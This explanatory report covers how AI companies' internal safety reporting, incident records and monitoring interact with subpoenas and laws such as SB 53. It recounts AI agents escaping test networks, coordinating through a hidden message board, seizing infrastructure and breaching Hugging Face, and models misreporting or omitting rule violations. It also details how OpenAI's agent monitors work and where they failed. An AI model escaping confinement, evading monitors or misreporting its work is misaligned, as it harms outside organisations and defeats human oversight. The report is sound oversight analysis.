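# Internal safety reporting at AI companies when courts and regulators intervene

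## What internal safety reporting is, and how the law can reach it

Internal safety reporting means people inside an organisation telling those in charge that something is unsafe or has already gone wrong. Airlines and hospitals have done it for decades. Companies that develop artificial intelligence do it too, and some of their reports come from software, such as an alert from a monitoring program or an AI model's written statement that it broke an instruction. A reporting channel is any set route for reporting a concern or incident to someone in the company with authority to act on it. Hotlines and standing instructions to tell one's manager count, but casual complaints to a colleague do not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists three channels for its staff in *Voluntary commitments*: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements,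 and an anonymous line for possible breaches of its own safety policy.

Investigators took an interest in what passes through these channels in 2026, after AI agents under test got out onto the internet and into other organisations' systems. (An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task of many steps by itself.) In the best-known case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, in July. State attorneys general then began to demand OpenAI's internal records. California served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sent demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.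 The European Union also made requests. None of these demands is a finding of wrongdoing. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said that the law can hold developers to account if they fail to prevent cyberattacks, and that his office was "committed to determining if that is the case here."

### An engineer's Monday

Suppose an engineer at a California company that trains very large models maintains the machines used to test them. On Monday she reads the weekend's logs and finds that a test agent, which should have stayed inside a closed network, reached someone else's website. She does not know how it got out or whether it did more than read a page. She reports what she found through the company's internal channel, attaches the log entries, and adds that she thinks the tests are unsafe until someone closes the gap.

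At that moment, the company holds both the write-up, which is with the team that runs the channel, and the logs, which are on its own servers. It has told nobody outside, and no regulator or court knows of the report. The website's operator may have a server log entry showing a visit from an unfamiliar address, but can't tell from that entry that the visitor was a stray test agent.

The engineer's submission has two parts, which the law treats differently. Her statement that the tests are unsafe is a concern report, meaning a person's statement that something is unsafe, unlawful or against company policy. The log entries belong to the incident record, which consists of the alerts, logs, messages and analysis that document a particular safety event. Logs accumulate whether or not anyone is concerned about them, and a person can report a concern before anything has happened. For example, OpenAI's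 *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts insufficient safeguards against a known risk and the emerging risks of a new model's capabilities as proper subjects for a safety concern.

The incident record helps an investigator establish what the agent did, while the concern report helps establish who in the company knew of a danger, and when. The concern report also has an author whom an employer could punish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, accordingly treated whistleblower protection and the reporting of harmful events as separate policy tools. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, also kept them separate. Companies send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while employees may take their concerns to the attorney general, among others.

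Suppose that on Tuesday the engineer, unhappy with the response, calls the attorney general's hotline. This disclosure to an outside body may contain the same words as Monday's write-up, but a public authority now has them, and the company may not know. OpenAI's policy "strongly" encourages staff to use the internal channels, but also tells them that they are always free to go to an outside authority and need not warn the company first. Telling an authority also differs from telling the public. SB 53 exempts employees' reports under the act and companies' incident reports from California's public records law, so a newspaper cannot get them from the state through a records request.

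### Three senses of "self-report"

A self-report is a report by the party responsible for the problem. The word causes confusion because that party can be a worker, a company or a model.

A worker's self-report is an admission. If the engineer herself had left a network port open on Friday and said so in her write-up, the document would be both a concern report and a self-report, and she would have more reason to hesitate before submitting it.

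A company's self-report is a notice to an authority about the company's own incident. Under SB 53, for example, a developer of the largest models must report to the Office of Emergency Services when it discovers what the statute calls a critical safety incident. That report is both a self-report and a disclosure to an outside body. The engineer's telephone call was not both, unless she caused the breach. Companies also notify people other than the authorities. By OpenAI's own account, given by a spokesman whom CBS News quoted in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, the company had "provided notifications to affected organizations" and published its findings.

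A model's self-report is a statement by an AI system about its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce, on request, a "confession" after its main answer. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the main answer. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, although the first did not appear to have 12 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

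In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That seems to be a percentage of all answers, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept at limited scale.

Models without such training disclose less. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying a claim that was on hold for a fraud review. The agents' final reports often left the violation out. The researchers had expected to need better evidence, so they identified violations only from the work tools' audit logs and the state of the server. The invented engineer would do well to check the same kinds of records.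 If her test agent's summary of its weekend run did not mention the outside website, the omission would not rule out that the agent had used it.

For legal purposes, a model's confession is best treated as part of the incident record. It is not a concern report, because no person made it and there is nobody to protect from retaliation. An investigator can demand it like any other text the company holds about an event.

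### Where the law takes hold

A legislature can require companies to have an internal reporting channel. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must give certain employees a reasonable way to report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must tell the employee each month what it is doing about the report. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The statute requires the channel for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition may not include an engineer who looks after test machines, in which case the statute would not require the developer to give that engineer access to the channel.

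The law can also require companies to report incidents externally. SB 53 gives a company 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The statute defines such incidents narrowly, so a company does not have to report every alarming thing an engineer writes up. The company first judges whether an event meets the definition.

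The law can also compel a company to hand over records that already exist. An authority can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce; the FTC's version is the civil investigative demand. In a lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant evidence during the stage called discovery. These tools apply to a safety channel in the same way as to a company's email, and none of them needs a statute about AI.

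A court order or settlement can go further and change who runs or oversees the channel. For example, it might require a company to send its safety reports to a board committee, or to accept a monitor, an outside person who checks that the company complies. This is the law's most intrusive power over a channel because it governs future reports.

Finally, the law can protect people who use the channel by treating their reports as protected disclosures, which means that the employer may not punish them for reporting. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the statute's safety rules.

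### Duty, promise and request

News reports about AI companies often conflate three kinds of obligation. One is a legal duty, which binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a court can impose consequences for a breach. In California, for example, a large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover.

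A voluntary promise binds a company only as far as the company chooses, unless a law makes it enforceable. Anthropic lists its staff reporting channels as voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the heads or senior executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House that commits them to "robust internal controls". CBS News described the accord as voluntary too. Such promises are weakest when a report has to go outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing outside assessors inside AI companies, proposes that serious findings go to a designated senior employee, then to an independent oversight body if they remain unresolved, and in exceptional cases to the government. The paper also says the outside steps may be difficult to establish while the assessments are voluntary. Companies could presumably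 refuse those steps, since they can refuse the assessments altogether.

Some promises become legal duties. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and penalises the developer for failing to comply with its own framework. So if the invented company had promised in its framework that a named safety officer would review every escape from a test network, and no officer looked at Monday's report, the attorney general could sue. This provision would not apply if the promise appeared only in a staff handbook.

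An informal government request is harder to recognise, because it can sound like an order. On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter that the attorneys general of fourteen other states had also signed. They asked the company to stop certain tests and to preserve its records of the Hugging Face intrusion, along with any concerns or complaints about safeguards in model testing. They also "demanded" that no employee suffer for protected whistleblowing. OpenAI could have ignored the letter without disobeying any court, but that would have been risky. The attorneys general warned of sanctions, which a court would impose, if evidence was lost and a lawsuit followed.

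Three weeks later, one of the fifteen states subpoenaed OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced on 24 August that it had issued the subpoena under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) covers many of the same topics as the letter, but it cites a statutory power and orders OpenAI to respond. Because the attorney general's office issued it rather than a judge, the state would have to ask a court to enforce it if OpenAI refused.

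Alabama's demands include the name of every OpenAI employee, officer or agent who has raised any concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and all documents relating to those concerns. Alabama could demand these without knowing that any particular report existed. If the invented company received a subpoena with the same wording, it would cover the engineer's write-up and her name, even though no one outside the company knew of either on Monday.

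## How the companies' own channels for staff concerns work

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades safety practices at nine AI developers, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a public policy on raising concerns. At OpenAI, the invented engineer could report almost any worry about the technology, and the company would check whether the right people had considered it. To use the channel whose rules Anthropic has published, she would have to allege that the company had failed to follow its own safety policy.

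### A report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers everyone who works for the company, including interns, contractors and other service providers, but it doesn't list former employees. They are covered only by an appendix for European Union countries, which also covers job applicants, suppliers and shareholders where EU whistleblower law requires it. If the engineer reported the stray agent after resigning, the policy would therefore protect her more clearly in Dublin than in San Francisco.

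OpenAI sorts reports into two classes. Misconduct is conduct that breaks the law or company policy, or that endangers people in the workplace. An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that the company's models or products could harm customers, third parties or society. Nearly everything that happens next depends on the class, but the two can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the document on how it manages severe risks, as an example of a safety concern, and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as an example of misconduct. If someone ran a test without a safeguard that the framework requires, the right class would seem to depend on whether they did so intentionally, which an engineer reading the logs afterward is unlikely to know.

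OpenAI staff can report misconduct to their manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, the security investigators, or the Integrity Line, a service that takes written and spoken reports. OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary working conversations because it believes such questions need a lot of context. Staff who feel uncomfortable with that, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line at any time. The Compliance team runs the line, tracks each concern and coordinates the review. When OpenAI (2026) announced the revised policy, it said that the line had operated around the clock since April 2024.

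She could stay anonymous on the Integrity Line. OpenAI tells staff that it cannot access metadata that would identify the sender, and that Compliance can ask a reporter questions through the line without learning who they are. If that is right, the company would have no name to hand over in response to a subpoena like Alabama's. The details in her report might still identify her, since few people maintain the test machines and fewer would have read those logs on Monday morning. For reporters who give their names, OpenAI promises to share the information only with people who need it. In the stricter EU appendix, it promises not to disclose a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without consent, unless the law requires it.

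Suppose the engineer reports misconduct because the logs show a colleague deliberately bypassing an access control. OpenAI aims to acknowledge her report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, then assigns a team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and works out whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The findings go to the appropriate manager, who agrees on the outcome and any discipline. The engineer should get an update within 30 days of her report, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and another message when OpenAI has resolved the issue. In some cases, including those involving retaliation, the company may contact her again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether she has suffered for reporting. It may also notify the board's Audit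 Committee if the allegations are serious enough.

The January revision appears to have added the deadlines. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for the Winter 2025 edition of its index, OpenAI said it had no specific timelines for acknowledging reports, giving updates or resolving them.

If the logs point to an unintended gap in the test network, she has a safety concern to report, and none of those deadlines applies. Compliance reviews the report with subject-matter experts to determine whether the right decision makers are deciding the matter, or have already decided it, with enough information. If so, the review can end there. Otherwise Compliance may take the issue to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance tells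 the reporter when the review is over, and the policy warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

One argument for this design is that a compliance officer can't settle a dispute between researchers over whether a test network is tight enough, and a formal inquiry into every such dispute would probably make people less willing to have them. But the review examines how a decision was made, so a well-informed decision to run a dangerous test would pass. The engineer might learn only that the right people knew of the gap and accepted it. Escalation to the Safety Advisory Group would not necessarily change that, because OpenAI's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to remove that power.

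OpenAI's policy does not require any category of safety concern to reach the board. It leaves that to Compliance's judgment, "as appropriate", and gives no example of a concern serious enough. It contains no right of appeal, does not specify how long OpenAI keeps reports, and offers no separate line for complaints about top executives. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said that staff could report to a board member or a board committee, but the policy's lists of contacts include neither, so an employee who relied on the policy alone would not know of that option.

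OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to outsiders, including leaks to the media, as misconduct, although the EU appendix describes limited circumstances in which European law may protect someone who goes public. The company also lists as misconduct using unapproved communication channels and failing to keep records under a legal hold, a company's internal instruction to preserve evidence. An employee who deleted messages under a hold would therefore violate the policy, apart from any consequences in court.

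The January text was still the one that the institute graded in its 2026 index, for which it collected evidence until 3 June.

### A report at Anthropic

In December 2025 Anthropic published the rules for one of its three staff channels, the anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Within days, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that the rules cover only suspected noncompliance with the RSP. Other violations of law and other misconduct fall under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published at the time.

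Anthropic wrote the rules for employees and board members. AIWI thought that research partners and the outside organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models could also use the channel, but wanted to confirm the extent of their access.

To report noncompliance, the engineer must connect her log entries to a commitment Anthropic made in the RSP, which may not address that kind of test at all. If it doesn't, she could still use the company's emergency system or its general forum for safety concerns, but the published rules cover neither.

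A report that does fit goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Jared Kaplan held that post in December 2025. A report about the officer's own behaviour goes to Anthropic's president. Staff can report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, an outside company. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks in 2026 for letting anonymous reporters and investigators exchange messages securely.

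This puts the report in front of someone who knows the RSP thoroughly but may also have made the decision that the reporter thinks was wrong. Sending complaints about him to the president helps only if the reporter knows that he made that decision. An engineer who reports that a test lacked a required safeguard, without knowing who waived it, may be reporting to the person who did. The institute also seems to have had a mixed view, giving Anthropic 5 out of 10 for having an impartial recipient of reports but 10 for having investigators who are independent of the department involved and have the necessary expertise.

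The engineer can be less sure what response to expect than someone reporting misconduct at OpenAI. The institute gave Anthropic zero both for acknowledging reports within a week and for updating the people who made them on progress within three months, which suggests that the policy sets no such deadlines. SB 53 separately requires monthly updates for covered employees. Anthropic also got zero for a right of appeal. AIWI's account mentions no point at which the board must learn of a report.

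Anthropic revised the policy within a few months. The institute dates the newer text to February 2026 in one place and, on its score sheet, to 24 March 2026, with the version number 3.3. Neither organisation sets out what Anthropic altered, and a comparison of their descriptions yields two possible differences, both doubtful:

- In December, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to the president. In 2026 the institute gave Anthropic zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. Anthropic may have dropped the arrangement, but the institute's model for such a channel is a direct line to a board committee, and the president is herself a senior executive.
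- In December, Anthropic promised to "measure and verify compliance" with the reporting policy through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. The institute gave it zero in 2026 for measuring how well the channel works. A promise that names no measures could earn that score without any change in the text.

Changes to the RSP itself matter more to employees who want to report something, because they can allege a breach only of commitments that the RSP still contains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. In version 3.0, earlier that year, Anthropic retreated from its commitments to pause development, and the institute urged it to reverse that change. An employee who thought Anthropic should have paused under the old terms could no longer report the failure to pause as noncompliance with the current policy. By contrast, OpenAI's category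 of safety concerns lets an employee report a danger whether or not the company ever promised to avoid it.

### What other developers disclose

Google has no public whistleblowing policy. According to the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Google's Code of Conduct names channels for raising concerns, forbids retaliation, and covers both employees and the extended workforce. In its answers to the institute's survey, Google said that its internal policies cover violations of its public AI safety framework, pressure to suppress safety concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or the public about what its AI can do. It also appears to have chosen the survey's most demanding answer on timelines: acknowledgment within seven days, updates within 30, an outcome within 90, and a right to go to regulators if the company misses those deadlines.

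Google's answer describes a better process than either published policy does, but outsiders cannot check it against the internal text. Despite that answer, the institute's graders gave Google zero for prompt acknowledgment and 2 out of 10 for feedback. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for developers to publish their policies, also cites an older evaluation of whistleblower systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three.

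Meta's Code of Conduct refers to an unpublished whistleblower and complaint policy, although the company's harassment policy and the address of its reporting line are public. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta was developing further procedures for AI risks in 2026. Employees would be able to report, anonymously if they wished, that the company had not complied with its framework for advanced AI, or that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. All reports would eventually reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Google discloses less about who would read an AI safety report, but Meta's procedures were still in development.

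xAI has disclosed less about its channels. The company has stated that its employees are protected when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, it said that staff could report anonymously, but that its policy specified no technical measures to protect their identity and no timelines. It also claimed that those who handle reports can investigate senior management without anyone's approval. It did not return the survey in 2026.

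The Future of Life Institute does not grade Microsoft, but names it, with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system, and mentions annual statistics as part of that openness. Any such statistics from Microsoft would presumably cover the whole company, so readers might learn little from them about its AI staff.

As for the remaining companies in the index, Alibaba's code of ethics directs reports to a compliance officer, and Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel. The institute found no public policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai.

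### Scoring the policies

The institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups: reporting channels, protection of reporters, investigation, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. It drew most of the criteria from an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines, and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and added the AI provisions itself. For evidence it used public documents and the companies' answers to 16 survey questions, most of them multiple choice. It gave a zero on any criterion for which it had no information.

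The Winter 2025 scores came out in early December 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and before OpenAI revised its own. The 2026 edition uses the same 29 criteria and reflects the newer policies.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | not scored | 0.5 |
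| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These numbers depend heavily on what a company tells the institute. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not respond to the survey. Meta responded in 2026, and its score more than doubled. Its score for AI-specific provisions rose from 0 to 8, even though Meta said it was still developing its procedures for AI risks. The increase may therefore reflect Meta's survey response more than any new protection for its staff.

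In answer to a 2025 survey question about staff who go to outside parties, including journalists, Anthropic said that its policy broadly protects them. On the Winter 2025 score sheet, the Future of Life Institute gave the company 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. In 2026, when the institute could read the published policy instead of relying on Anthropic's answer, it gave the company zero. Perhaps one of Anthropic's unpublished policies contains that protection, but an employee who has only the public document can't count on it.

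One of OpenAI's scores looks like a mistake. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave the company zero for a system that lets anonymous reporters and investigators communicate, down from 10 in the Winter 2025 edition, although OpenAI's policy explicitly describes such a system. Google and Meta also fell from 10 to zero on this criterion. A change in scoring seems more likely than three companies shutting down the same feature within months.

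The institute also made a mistake in OpenAI's favour, at least from the engineer's point of view. It gave the company full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but OpenAI promises those deadlines only for reports of misconduct. Neither deadline applies to AI safety concerns, even though the index is supposed to be about AI safety.

The overall score is the average of the five group averages, so giving OpenAI its 10 for anonymous communication would raise it from 5.4 to about 5.6. Also removing its credit for the two deadlines would lower it to about 4.8. Since two or three judgments can move a company's score that far, the 0.3 gap between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is no basis for ranking them. The scores are better evidence of large differences, such as the one between these three and xAI, and of the criteria that every company fails.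 None of the nine companies scored anything for an outside audit of its reporting system or for monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation. OpenAI's check comes after only 30 to 45 days.

### Whether a channel works

AIWI objects that even a good policy doesn't show that the channel behind it works. When it welcomed Anthropic's publication, AIWI said, "Policies are statements – not action". A company can have excellent rules but too few investigators to follow them. Managers can ignore the procedure, or punish a reporter in ways too subtle for the policy to cover. The institute, for example, called the quality scores for Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

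AIWI still wants companies to publish their policies. It began a campaign for this in July 2025, which had more than 35 signatories by December, including former employees of AI companies. The campaign distinguishes three levels of openness. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including the channels, investigation procedure and protections. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs. OpenAI reached Level 1 in October 2024, after revelations about its restrictive non-disparagement terms. AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator.

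The difference between how OpenAI handles its two classes of report is a good argument for Level 1, because anyone who reads the policy can see that safety concerns have no deadlines and can press OpenAI to add them. Nobody outside Google can examine and challenge its timelines in this way.

AIWI bases its claim that written policies fail in practice at AI companies on interviews and an anonymous survey of current and former insiders. It reports that a large share of those interviewed did not know of or understand their company's internal system. One respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected that using official channels would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. One former insider said managers would automatically learn that an employee had taken training on the internal process. AIWI doesn't say how many people it asked, and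 people who talk to a whistleblower organisation may trust their employers less than their colleagues do. The accounts make the problem plausible but can't establish how common it is.

Outcome figures could help outsiders judge how well a company's channel works. AIWI and the institute want roughly the same figures. The four most useful to outsiders would be the number of reports received, how long they took to close, the share the company upheld, and the number of reporters who complained of retaliation. All four need careful interpretation.

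The number of reports is the easiest measure to misread, because a low figure may mean that little goes wrong or that nobody trusts the channel. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits. This correlation may exist because well-run companies are better both at collecting reports and at staying out of court, but it is still evidence against treating a high number as a bad sign. The share of anonymous reports over time would help to interpret the total, because a rising share could mean that staff had become more afraid to give their names.

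Time to close would be especially informative for OpenAI's safety concerns, because the policy sets no time limit for them. But a company can close reports quickly by dismissing them, so outsiders would also need to know what share were upheld. That figure may not exist for safety concerns, because Compliance decides only whether the right people are handling the matter, not whether the reporter was right about the danger. OpenAI would have to count something else, such as how many concerns changed a decision or reached the board's committee.

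Complaints of retaliation are the most direct evidence that using the channel is dangerous, but people who fear retaliation may not complain about it. AIWI therefore also suggests publishing what share of people who report concerns later leave the company. To explain why this matters, it cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets. Three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards from the commission in 2021 had first tried to address the problem inside their organisations, and 95% of the retaliation cases the commission documented involved people who had reported internally first. The second figure does not show how risky an internal report is, because most whistleblowers start inside and an employer can retaliate only against someone it knows has made a report.

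If an AI company received only five safety reports in a year, publishing a detailed table of outcomes might let colleagues guess who made the reports. AIWI has suggested that Anthropic publish its figures in redacted form, and a company could also combine figures from several years.

No major AI company regularly publishes figures on its internal reporting system, according to AIWI, and the Future of Life Institute gave all nine developers in its 2026 index zero for measuring the effectiveness of their systems. Anthropic has perhaps come closest, since AIWI reports that it informally shared some information about the use of its system with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during a review of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Companies in other industries publish more. A 2024 study that AIWI cites found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies released statistics on their whistleblowing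 cases, most of them in the annual report.

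## How incidents are detected, recorded and self-reported

Staff reports are only one way a company can learn of an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on severe AI risks, also lists automated monitoring, user feedback, reviews of activity on and off its platform, and notices from regulators or the press. In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, OpenAI learned what its agents had done to outsiders by talking to the victim in one case and by searching old records in the other.

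### From a possible incident to a decision

OpenAI has an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan for possible incidents from all these sources. Staff first decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the teams concerned. A response team then establishes the cause, scope and impact, and contains the incident if necessary. Longer-term repairs follow, sometimes with a written retrospective. The company also determines whether the law requires it to report the incident and, if not, whether it should tell outsiders anyway. If it has to report, it uses the findings from the investigation and repairs.

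That order suits a short investigation. When an investigation takes weeks, outsiders may wait weeks too, unless a legal deadline forces an earlier notice.

The framework's section on incidents gives no severity levels or time limits of OpenAI's own, so an outsider can't tell how bad an event must be before executives or lawyers hear of it. OpenAI has disclosed a little more about how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. In the system it described in March 2026, GPT-5.4 reviewed each agent's work. According to AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the system rated each interaction's severity within 30 minutes of its completion and alerted two teams of people to possible anomalies. If this automated first rating was too low, perhaps nobody would look at the interaction, and the incident record would consist of a transcript and a low severity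 rating.

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents* claims, according to one commenter, that the company's monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, plus other behaviour. That is a good sign, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison can't show how much the staff and the monitor both missed.

### Alerts, and who is awake to read them

OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion, which began during cybersecurity tests run without its monitors for misaligned behaviour (conduct the developer does not intend, such as deception or unauthorised access). OpenAI described the new system on 29 October. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site, gives the fullest account of the system's stages.

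The first check, which needs the least computing power, uses small classifiers to look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. The system also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag, because OpenAI is still finding out whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further automated step compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

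According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends activity from training runs for its most advanced models and from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, directly to the language model for review, without first using the classifiers. The model checks the activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, because a single turn can last a long time.

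OpenAI cites one real incident as evidence that the system works. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. These figures come from OpenAI, which chose to publish the case and gives no detection rates that would show how typical it was.

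The September model was in training, the only activity for which OpenAI's alerts can wake someone at any hour. Alerts about other activity go out only in working hours because false alarms are too frequent, and OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex use. If the invented engineer's company had the same arrangement, an alert about her stray test agent on Saturday could have waited until Monday, when she was reading the logs anyway.

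In August OpenAI set itself a 30-minute target for alerts. The 30 minutes begins when the activity reaches the monitoring system, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), so the target doesn't apply to activity that never reaches it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, tested the version of the system that OpenAI had in July, before the expansion, and found that some activity it should have covered could escape review. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

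In August, OpenAI also described a rule for pausing activity flagged as suspicious unless someone showed within 30 minutes that the flag was a false alarm. It was still working on this safeguard at the end of October.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face intrusion through its new monitors. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody outside the company has published a check of this result. OpenAI built the expanded system after studying the incident, an advantage it will not have with the next one. The replay also measures only when an alert would have gone out, and in the real incident OpenAI's staff had several alerts and observations before the breach, none of which prevented it.

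### Hugging Face: three signs and a customer inquiry

The first sign came around 26 May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, according to the company's technical report on the incident. Agents that should have been working in isolation were leaving notes for one another on the board. The team also saw cases of internet access that OpenAI did not allow.

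On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that its agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' activity grew until it knocked out a shared software service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

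Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. One team had seen an agent using the message board six weeks before the tests resumed, and on-call responders had come across it ten days before. This information had not reached the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, who did not know when the tests resumed that the board existed or why it mattered.

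OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. Its staff had incomplete information on 27 June, and researchers see odd behaviour from agents under test so often that stopping every time would be impractical. The decision after 5 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had evidence that agents had taken over part of the company's infrastructure.

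Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems, and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another internal alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response. Citing a talk that OpenAI gave in August, Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company discovered its responsibility by asking the victim to cancel stolen credentials.

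OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day in a post titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026). The title leaves out whose models caused the incident. An update on 29 July named the outside advisers on the investigation. The talk at the Black Hat security conference followed on 5 August. On 26 August, OpenAI published the technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

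OpenAI discovered the incident in stages. It knew on 27 June that agents were misusing a test, on 5 July that its own systems had been compromised, and on 20 July that it had probably played a part in an attack on another company. A deadline that runs from discovery could start on any of these dates, depending on what a statute requires the company to have discovered. If only 20 July counts, OpenAI was quick, since it told Hugging Face the same day and the public one day later.

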